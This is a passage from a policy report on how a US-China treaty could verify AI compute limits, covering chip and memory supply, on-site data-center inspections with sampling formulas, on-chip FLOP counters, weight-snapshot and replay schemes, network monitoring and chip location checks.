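The memory sources in this table are partly guesses. Epoch AI estimates smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues say the same distributors had supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips. An inspector who counted only loose stacks would miss memory that arrived this way.

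A limit on HBM would also miss half of Huawei's output in 2026. The 950PR has the same logic die as the 950DT but moves data in and out of memory at 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. The slower memory makes it less useful for some AI work but doesn't change its peak arithmetic rate. Counting all accelerator memory would include the 950PR, but inspectors would have to distinguish memory meant for accelerators from the large supply that goes into phones and computers.

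Customer purchases can help test Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000, half of that estimate, at one data center. If Huawei delivered them all in 2026 and also supplied many to other customers, Epoch AI's estimate would probably be too low.

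### Foreign plants and China's own

Most of the chips in American data centers come from a small group of suppliers. Scher and colleagues say that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips. Inspectors at TSMC and the three foreign makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could cover most of the new supply to American data centers.

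But China and the United States couldn't grant access to all these plants, because many are in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan's participation is especially delicate because of its political status. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling inspections there on the nuclear inspections that Taiwan accepts under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The Chinese government could open the country's plants without asking another government, but inspectors would have a more complicated system to follow. SMIC is adding advanced capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, while Huawei is building its own plants, partly through a network of shell companies. CXMT has its main plant in Hefei and is expanding in Shanghai and Beijing. Foreign HBM makers stack their own memory, but Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are developing the ability to stack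 it for CXMT. Inspectors would have to compare records from several companies to check that no wafers disappeared between them.

The required accuracy also differs between the two countries. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000. A 5% error in counting Nvidia's output would be 1.15 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire production. China might therefore insist on a much smaller percentage error at the plants that supply Nvidia than the United States would need at SMIC.

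## Counting chips by on-site inspection

Factory records can show how many accelerators a country has made, but not where they are now. The most direct way to find out is to enter data centers and count them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective and considers it possible within about a year, but also calls it invasive and costly. The paper is mainly about American checks on exported chips, whereas a treaty would require the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their own data centers.

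### Precedents from missile and nuclear inspections

The United States and Russia inspected each other's long-range nuclear weapons under New START, which expired in February 2026. Each side assigned a unique identifier to every missile and heavy bomber and declared its location. Inspectors then visited the bases to check the weapons against the declaration. Each side could make 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. In the treaty's second year, the United States made 14 visits and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

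START I had allowed 28 visits a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that, under New START, one visit to a base with deployed weapons covered what had previously taken two. The number of sites also fell. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 Russian sites under New START, down from 70 sites in four countries under START I. If each side used its full quota, the average gap between visits to a site therefore fell from 2.5 years to just under two.

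The same quota would cover data centers less well. If inspectors chose 18 of the 106 operational Chinese sites on Strider's list at random each year, any one site would have a 17% chance of a visit.

Missile inspectors could also measure a physical signal. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and their first stages looked the same. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists similar equipment specified for START I, including a neutron detector with counting times of 150 or 1,000 seconds, a weak radioactive source to calibrate it, and a calculator.

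Accelerators emit no distinctive radiation, so inspectors have to open a server or run it to learn what it contains. Accelerators are also far more numerous than missiles and easier to move. The 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes, which eight large trucks could carry away overnight.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer model because it tracks large amounts of nuclear material at civilian sites. It compares buildings with their declared designs, takes inventories, and uses seals and cameras between visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adapts these methods to AI chips.

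### Inside a declared data center

Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, with four servers to a rack. The table shows what each step of an inspection could confirm.

| Step | What inspectors learn | Metric it helps confirm | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the declaration | What should be there | None by itself | Leave chips off the list |
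| Comparing the building with its plans | Rooms, power supply and cooling | Maximum power | Hide a room |
| Counting halls and racks | Number of servers | Upper limit on declared chips | Install dummy servers |
| Checking serial numbers | Identity of sampled chips | Chip count | Copy the labels |
| Opening and running sampled servers | Number and type of chips in each | Chip count, die area, memory, peak FLOP/s | Replace the chips after the visit |
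| Checking seals and camera records | Changes since the last visit | Whether the earlier count still holds | Fake a seal or a video feed |

The declaration would include serial numbers, a rack map and delivery records. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the operator name the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The declaration is much more useful if someone other than the operator can confirm it. Nvidia's sales records could help confirm it for many American sites, but for Ascend chips inspectors would want their own counts from Chinese chip plants.

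Inspectors then measure the building. If it is 50 metres wide and its outer wall is 10 metres longer than the rooms and walls inside add up to, 500 square metres are missing from the plans. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100-equivalents, that space could hold 2,500 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could find such a room by following power cables and cooling pipes, which would also help them establish the site's maximum power.

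The example site has 3,125 racks. If counting the servers in one rack takes 20 seconds, four people could finish in under five hours. Inspectors would also need to watch the exits during the count, so that nobody could move servers into a room that had already been checked.

The inspectors should compare the list with the halls in both directions. They can detect missing chips by picking serial numbers from the list and looking for those chips in the halls, and extra chips by picking servers in the halls and looking them up on the list. Export officials worry mainly about missing chips, but a state evading a treaty limit also has reason to hide extra ones. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just left for another site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period, which would make that excuse harder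 to use.

### The dummy servers

The Supermicro smuggling case suggests that serial numbers alone are weak evidence. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that smugglers sent real servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection. Two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas and boxes. The replicas were in a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025.

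The defendants later reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection, according to the indictment. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, while Fortune (2026) reports an allegation that the replicas fooled the inspectors. The defendants are presumed innocent, and no court has tested these claims.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining labels for tampering and checking that equipment works. They also want inspectors to verify the credentials of everyone they meet, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

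Recent accelerators contain a secret cryptographic key, which is harder to copy than a label and which a working chip can use to prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then using the key for confirmation. A short test of speed and memory could also expose a cheaper chip in an H100's housing.

Combined with the teardown of a few samples, a confirmed count of each chip type also gives the site's total die area and memory.

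### How many servers to open

Suppose a site has *N* servers, of which *D* are false, and inspectors open *n* different servers at random. The chance of finding at least one false server follows from the hypergeometric distribution:

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every opened server is genuine. If the sample is a small part of the total, a simpler formula is nearly as accurate, where *p* is the share of servers that are false:

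P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% false servers and a sample of 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The simpler formula gives a minimum sample of 299 for a site of any size. The exact formula gives slightly smaller samples:

| Servers at the site | False servers | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |

A large site therefore needs hardly any more checks than a medium one to find the same percentage of false servers. But 1% of a large site is a lot of hardware, amounting to 125 servers, or 1,000 chips, at the example site. Even if 300 checks found no false servers, inspectors couldn't rule out that the site had somewhat fewer than 125.

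The sample needed depends heavily on the size of the violation. If an operator had replaced 1,250 of 12,500 servers, enough to hold 10,000 H100s, inspectors who opened 29 at random would have a 95% chance of finding a replaced one. If the operator had replaced only two servers, which hold 16 H100s, inspectors would have to open about 9,700 for the same chance. Random checks are therefore practical for the 10,000-chip limit that Miotti and colleagues propose, but not for detecting a loss as small as the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty.

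Opening 300 servers exposes 2,400 chips, but these aren't 2,400 independent samples. An operator would probably replace whole servers, so if one chip is false, the other seven in its server often are too.

The formulas also assume that inspectors recognise every false server they open. If they recognise only a share *q*, the chance becomes:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If a check detects a false server 50% of the time, checking 300 servers at a site where 1% are false gives a 78% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors read only the labels and the false servers carry perfect copies, they will find none, however many they check. A better check can therefore matter more than a larger sample. In a warehouse where half the servers were dummies, turning on five at random would give a 97% chance of finding at least one.

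### Seals and cameras between visits

Operators regularly remove chips for repair, so a count soon goes out of date. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If the operator reported replacing 1,000, it could remove another 550 working chips by reporting them as faulty. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the operator to keep faulty chips until the next visit.

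Inspectors could seal servers as well as power meters. The example site would need 12,500 seals to cover every server, or 3,125 if inspectors sealed only the racks. Sealing racks would be cheaper, but one repair would break a seal that protects 32 chips. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, about the number needed to seal every server at two such sites. Inspectors could check a random sample of seals, using the same formula as for servers.

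Cameras can show who opened a rack and what they carried away. The IAEA already uses surveillance cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras in data centers, aimed at the chips. They also propose joint monitoring of the exits, where they think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

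The video also has to be authentic. AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a full server hall, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that sign their footage cryptographically and are in view of each other. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to create a virtual boundary around guarded items. An operator would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. The IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the closest commercial model they found records location and time.

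If fixed cameras aren't possible, staff can carry a camera through the halls while an inspector gives unpredictable instructions by video. This needs less travel than a visit, but staff control everything outside the frame.

### Why clean sites say nothing about secret ones

Random sampling inside declared halls can't reveal an undeclared data center. Suppose a state declares 100,000 genuine chips and has another 20,000 at a secret site. In the formula, *N* covers only the declared chips and *D* is zero, so the chance of finding a false one is zero even if inspectors check all 100,000. They would get the same result if the secret site didn't exist, so a clean inspection is no evidence of whether it does.

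Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and that three of those investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

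Baker and colleagues treat accounting for known data centers and showing that no hidden ones exist as separate tasks. Inspections can help with the second task if inspectors have an independent total of the state's chips. If factory records show that a state received 120,000 chips and inspectors find only 100,000, the state has to explain the other 20,000, although the records can't show where they are.

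Inspectors could also visit suspicious undeclared sites, which arms control experts call a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest that this might mean visiting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data center. The nuclear test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, offers a precedent for broad searches. Wasil and colleagues note that it would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A search for chips would need to start quickly, because a few trucks could empty a 10,000-chip site within a day or so.

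### Staff, time and money

If two people needed half an hour to open and test a server, 300 servers would take 300 person-hours. Ten inspectors could finish in about four days. This is comparable to a nuclear inventory, which can take up to ten IAEA inspectors 7 to 14 days at a large facility.

The interruption would probably be tolerable for a site this size. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. If opening a server had the same effect, the site would lose 30,000 chip-days over 300 checks, less than 0.1% of its annual capacity.

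Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. He assumed that chips keep logs of their activity, and calculated that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

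The number of checks rises in proportion to the world's total computing power. Shavit assumed a world total equivalent to 30 million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI has counted so far. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 will probably soon push the total past that figure.

Counting chips takes fewer checks than searching for training runs. If a complete registry listed 20 million chips and 10,000 of them were missing, inspectors who checked about 6,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing. But they might have to visit hundreds of sites to do so.

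To reduce travel, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly selected chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This could show, for example, that an exported chip is still in Malaysia. It would be less useful for a treaty limiting China's own chips, because a courier could bring a chip from a secret site elsewhere in China before the deadline.

Governments have little practical experience to support these estimates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes trial inspections as a step toward an international agency. The US Bureau of Industry and Security struggles to carry out its existing checks. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect a shortage even if Congress approves the request. They suggest that accredited private auditors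 could do some of the work.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Operators may object that inspectors would learn the site's networking and cooling designs, or get close enough to steal a model. Governments may also run military or intelligence work in the same building. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the access that lets a state prove compliance can also make it less secure.

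Arms control negotiators have dealt with similar objections through managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive details as long as inspectors can still check compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random to inspect.

In a data center, the operator could stop the work on sampled servers and remove their storage drives. Its own technicians could open the servers while inspectors watched, so that no foreign inspector touched the hardware. The operator could also cover network equipment, but inspectors would need to check that no cover was large enough to hide a server.

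Shavit suggests taking sampled chips to a neutral site, again without their storage. This would keep inspectors out of the halls, which a security agency might prefer. But inspectors could then no longer count the racks or look for hidden rooms, which is their best chance of finding undeclared chips at the data center.

States have accepted considerable intrusion before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Counting chips also reveals less than checking what the chips compute, because inspectors don't need to see code, data or models.

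Military data centers are harder to inspect, since even the number of chips in them may be secret. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would let inspectors enter a data center without entering a base. A treaty could instead exempt military sites, but a state could then put any number of chips in them.

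## On-chip counters and the verification of training FLOP

Counting the chips in a data center shows how much computing its owner could do, but not what the owner did with them. In 90 days at 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform a single training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, run thirty experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, or answer customers' queries the whole time. The building and chips would look the same in every case, and electricity use would be similar. Power traces can help distinguish training from inference, but they don't show how much of the training went into one model.

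A treaty with the 10²⁵ limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would ban the single run but allow all thirty experiments. The two uses differ in their software, because a long run keeps updating the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), while each experiment starts with new ones. An inspector therefore needs evidence from inside the machines showing how many operations they performed and which model those operations trained.

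### What existing counters record

Nvidia's chips already measure their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that an owner can collect once a second without slowing the chip. They cover power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip is, and data traffic to and from the server. None of them counts operations. "GPU utilization" is the share of time when the chip was running any program, so it can be 100% while most of the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data.

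These readings are better at identifying the kind of work. Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in 20 ways and tested their classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training that ran on several chips at once. It detected between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version. The largest tests used eight GPUs. The classifier doesn't estimate a run's size.

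The H100 also has counters closer to what a treaty needs. According to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), they track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and detailed readings can be very slow to collect. Rahman and Tajdari mention a monitoring scheme that added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A treaty would instead need a simple running total, which should add far less time.

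### Turning readings into a FLOP total

Suppose each chip kept a running total for every number format. An inspector could then calculate:

total FLOP = sum over all chips and formats of (final reading − initial reading)

If the counters on 10,000 chips each rose by 3.1 × 10²¹ operations during a run, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵. The inspector would also need a log of which job each chip was running and when, because each counter includes operations from every job its chip runs.

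A true operation counter stops when the chip is idle. Without one, the inspector has to assume a utilization rate, which leaves the same uncertainty as an estimate from a power meter.

Recomputation makes the counter record more operations than training the model requires. Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the model's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as many operations. To save memory, developers often discard results from the forward pass and compute them again later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the step takes a third more operations. A run that needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations without recomputation would register as 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit.

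Failures also cause repeated work, because developers restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each of the 419 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had wasted ten minutes, about 5% of the run's time would have been spent repeating work. A treaty limit could apply to every operation, which would be easier to check, or only to those that contributed to the finished model, which would require inspectors to examine the software.

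The number format can change the total even more. The table uses Nvidia's peak rates for its older A100 chip, as Kimpson and colleagues list them.

| Format on an A100 | Peak, trillion operations a second | Operations in one day at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 19.5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| TF32, a reduced-precision format | 156 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |
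| 8-bit integer | 624 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The same chip can therefore perform 32 times as many operations in a day in one format as in another. Weighting each operation by its bit length, as US export rules do for chip speeds, would make the 16-bit and 8-bit totals equal, but the 32-bit total would still be only an eighth as large. A counter that included only floating-point operations, the literal meaning of "FLOP", would also miss integer operations.

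### Signed readings and compute accounting

A chip could sign its readings with its secret key, as a sealed power meter would. It would also need secure boot, which lets it start only with approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it. An inspector could send a new random number for the chip to include in each reading, so that the operator couldn't submit an old reading.

Reading and signing a total should take very little computing time. Redesigning and replacing the chips is the larger burden. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security blocks would track how much of an approved allowance the chip had used. Ten thousand of these blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But Ansari also cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment four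 more years, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Signed records of training exist on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working proof of concept that records and signs hashes of a training job's materials and results. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The system supports only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, so it is far from a frontier training run.

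A signed record of one run also doesn't show that the operator did nothing else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a solution called compute accounting, in which the operator proves what workloads it ran and shows that they add up to the data center's full capacity. For example, 10,000 H100s have 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If signed records accounted for 20 million of these, the other 1.6 million could provide 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic they could provide 1.2 × 10²⁵, so an inspector couldn't quite rule out a prohibited run even with 93% of the chip-hours accounted for.

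### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit's scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* uses the weights themselves as evidence. It works in five steps:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware briefly stops the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy, while the firmware saves a hash where the owner can't alter it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each run, with the training data in order, the settings, and complete copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Inspectors receive only hashes of this transcript.
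3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to identify a training transcript that leads to those weights.
5. The two sides repeat parts of that training on a computer cluster they both trust. If the results match, inspectors can use the transcript to establish the run's training FLOP.

The scheme is practical because inspectors only need to find one chip from a prohibited run. Shavit calculates how many they must check in each inspection period:

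s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fm)))] × m / T

Here *s* is the number of chips to inspect, *p* the desired chance of detection, and *H* the training limit in FLOP. The owner has *C* chips that each perform *a* operations a day, and the run lasts *T* days. Each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, and an inspection period lasts *m* days. *H* / (*aTC*) is the smallest share of the owner's chips that could complete the run, and 1 − e^(−*fm*) is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot in an inspection period.

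Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of 10²⁵ operations over a year, which takes at least 317 of the chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Inspectors would then need to check about 63 chips a month to have a 90% chance of detecting the run over the year. For a limit of 10²⁴ operations, they would need to check about 630 a month.

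These figures apply to runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot from the first 10²⁵ operations isn't evidence of a violation, because the owner could have stopped in time. To catch runs that barely exceed the limit, inspectors could set *H* to half the limit and check about twice as many chips.

Shavit identifies three sources of continuing overhead: pausing the chips, storing checkpoints that may each take terabytes, and repeating some of the training. He doesn't measure them, but points out that owners would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than 20%. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory and detect when a chip is training a model. Until it can do that reliably, Shavit would exempt some chips used for other work, and inspectors couldn't verify anything about those chips.

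The least certain step is proving that a transcript is genuine. Researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass earlier versions of the check, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work. Three years later, Ansari still rated the approach as needing research and development.

### Repeating sampled work on a trusted cluster

To check a transcript, a verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and compares the results:

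‖W − W′‖ < ε

*W* is the set of weights the owner declared, *W′* is the result of repeating the calculation, and *ε* is the largest difference the verifier will accept. The results rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. *OVIG* (2026) says that exact replay is hard in training software optimized for speed, and that cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation still require too much computation for routine use on large models. It instead compares gradients, the values training uses to update the weights, and accepts small differences.

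*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to verify scientists' training runs by sampling. The scientist divides a run into short segments and publishes a hash that covers all their checkpoints. A random number then determines which segments the verifier will repeat, so the scientist can't prepare only those segments in advance. The verifier compares the difference between the two sets of final weights with how far the weights moved during the segment, because a small difference means little if the weights hardly moved.

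If 5% of the segments were false and the verifier could recognise every false one, checking 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations split into 10,000 equal segments, that means repeating 0.6% of the work, which 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization could do in about five days. Storage could be a bigger burden, since 10,000 checkpoints of 5 terabytes each would need 50,000 terabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by deleting the checkpoints it didn't select after each pass through the training data. Developers of large language models often make only about one pass, so they would need to publish hashes and delete checkpoints more often.

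The host state wouldn't want the inspecting state to copy its models during this process. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state supply and secure the trusted cluster's chips, while the host controls everything that leaves the building. The host could limit the output to a few results, such as pass or fail. The cluster might need Ascends to repeat work done on Ascends, because another maker's chips could round numbers differently, and the verifier would have to accept larger mismatches between the original and repeated results. If the cluster used Ascends, the inspecting state would have to trust them too.

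*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another version in which a customer repeats blocks of work inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed so that the processor's owner can't read or alter what's inside. The customer can check many blocks in parallel on separate machines. This protects the model's secrets without a special building, but the result is only as reliable as the processor's security.

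A successful repeat shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but not that the chips had no time for other work. Baker and colleagues would also check whether the declared work took longer than necessary. If a training step takes 8 seconds on a cluster like the owner's, but the owner reports 10, a fifth of the time is unexplained. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ hidden operations in that fifth of the time.

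### Monitoring the network

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors record a random sample of this traffic using network taps on the cables between servers or racks. A secure computer would then check whether the sample was consistent with the declared work. This could help reveal false declarations and large undeclared jobs, but the taps and the methods for analyzing their data still need development.

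*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on the connections between a data center and the outside world. It would hash everything that entered or left, and inspectors could later ask the owner to produce the data behind any hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

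The device is meant to make it hard for the owner to get the results of hidden training out of the building. It wouldn't count FLOP or stop the training itself. Even with the device, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second through tiny variations in its answers to customers, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

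Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Other companies' equipment already processes traffic at much higher speeds, so the low speed is probably a limit of the simulation, not the design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

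Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network instead of analyzing its traffic. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside, enough for text answers but not for efficient training with other groups. On its own, a group of 128 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, less than half of Scher and colleagues' main training limit. Limiting bandwidth this way could restrict large runs without a FLOP counter and with only minor changes to existing technology. But newer methods of distributed training could get around the bandwidth limit. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links.

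### Trusting chips that a rival owns or designed

Signed readings and weight snapshots depend on a chip that the owner can keep, open and study for years. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat the chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage this usually leaves. Ansari also thinks hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, because no hardware can be completely secure against a state.

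Existing security features give little reason for confidence. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure startup. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after they make a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Under a treaty between the United States and China, inspectors would also have to trust the chip's designer. American inspectors would rely on Huawei when reading the counter on an Ascend chip, and Chinese inspectors would rely on Nvidia when reading the one on an H100. A valid signature proves which key signed a total, but not that the total is correct. A designer and an owner working together, perhaps on their government's orders, could produce false totals with valid signatures.

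China's move to domestic chips makes this harder for the United States. When Chinese data centers bought mainly Nvidia chips, American inspectors could at least have trusted the designer. With Huawei's Ascend chips, they would have to treat both the designer and the owner as potential adversaries.

### Location checks and China's challenge to Nvidia

A dispute over chip location shows how little either side trusts the other's hardware. Location checks use a chip's secret key and the time a signal takes to reach it. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

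maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer for the chip.

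Location checks are much closer to wide use than FLOP counters. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, which is probably around 1% of the world's AI compute. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and report suspected diversion. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that it had not become law by early December.

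In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether such features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to secure systems. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia denied this and planned its location feature as optional software that customers would install themselves. Security specialists say that location checks don't have to weaken a chip's security. But China can't confirm this from Nvidia's assurances alone, and a FLOP counter would raise the same suspicion because it would report on the chip's work as well as its location.

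### What access to Ascend firmware would require

The United States would have the same problem with a counter on an Ascend. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced protected computing features for AI chips, so some of the necessary parts may exist. To rely on them, American inspectors would probably need:

- the firmware's source code and the tools to build it, so that they could confirm that the chips run the code they reviewed;
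- a record of every firmware version Huawei has approved, and notice of new ones;
- the chip's design files, and scans of randomly selected chips to compare with them;
- permission to run known workloads on those chips and check the counter's totals.

They would have to repeat much of this for each version of the Ascend. The 910C might need two sets of scans, because some of its logic dies come from TSMC and others may come from SMIC.

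China would presumably demand the same access to Nvidia's chips. Both companies would have to reveal valuable designs, and each government would learn about weaknesses in hardware that the other depends on. Even full access might not be enough to verify the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review of ways to verify chip design and manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

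### Monitoring devices outside the chip

External devices, such as network taps and Kimpson's current sensor, could avoid much of this problem because inspectors wouldn't have to rely on a counter inside the other side's accelerator. Both sides could agree on a simple design, help oversee its manufacture and, as with power meters, dismantle random samples. Baker and colleagues expect that engineers could add some versions to existing chips.

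Cankaya and colleagues go further and try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Their device uses passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre into two identical signals. Each side can use its own equipment to check what the other side's equipment sends. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result.

A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside each accelerator, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tries to open it. This processor would monitor data entering and leaving the chip and could keep its own FLOP total. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari said the approach still needed research and development, and noted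 that nobody had published how much it would slow the chips.

An external processor would also have to be programmed to interpret the data it receives. For Ascends, Huawei would have to explain how its chips encode instructions and exchange data, and inspectors would have to test that explanation on sample chips. Huawei would still have to disclose a lot, but less than if it handed over the full chip design and firmware.

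## Ranking the metrics by how well they can be checked

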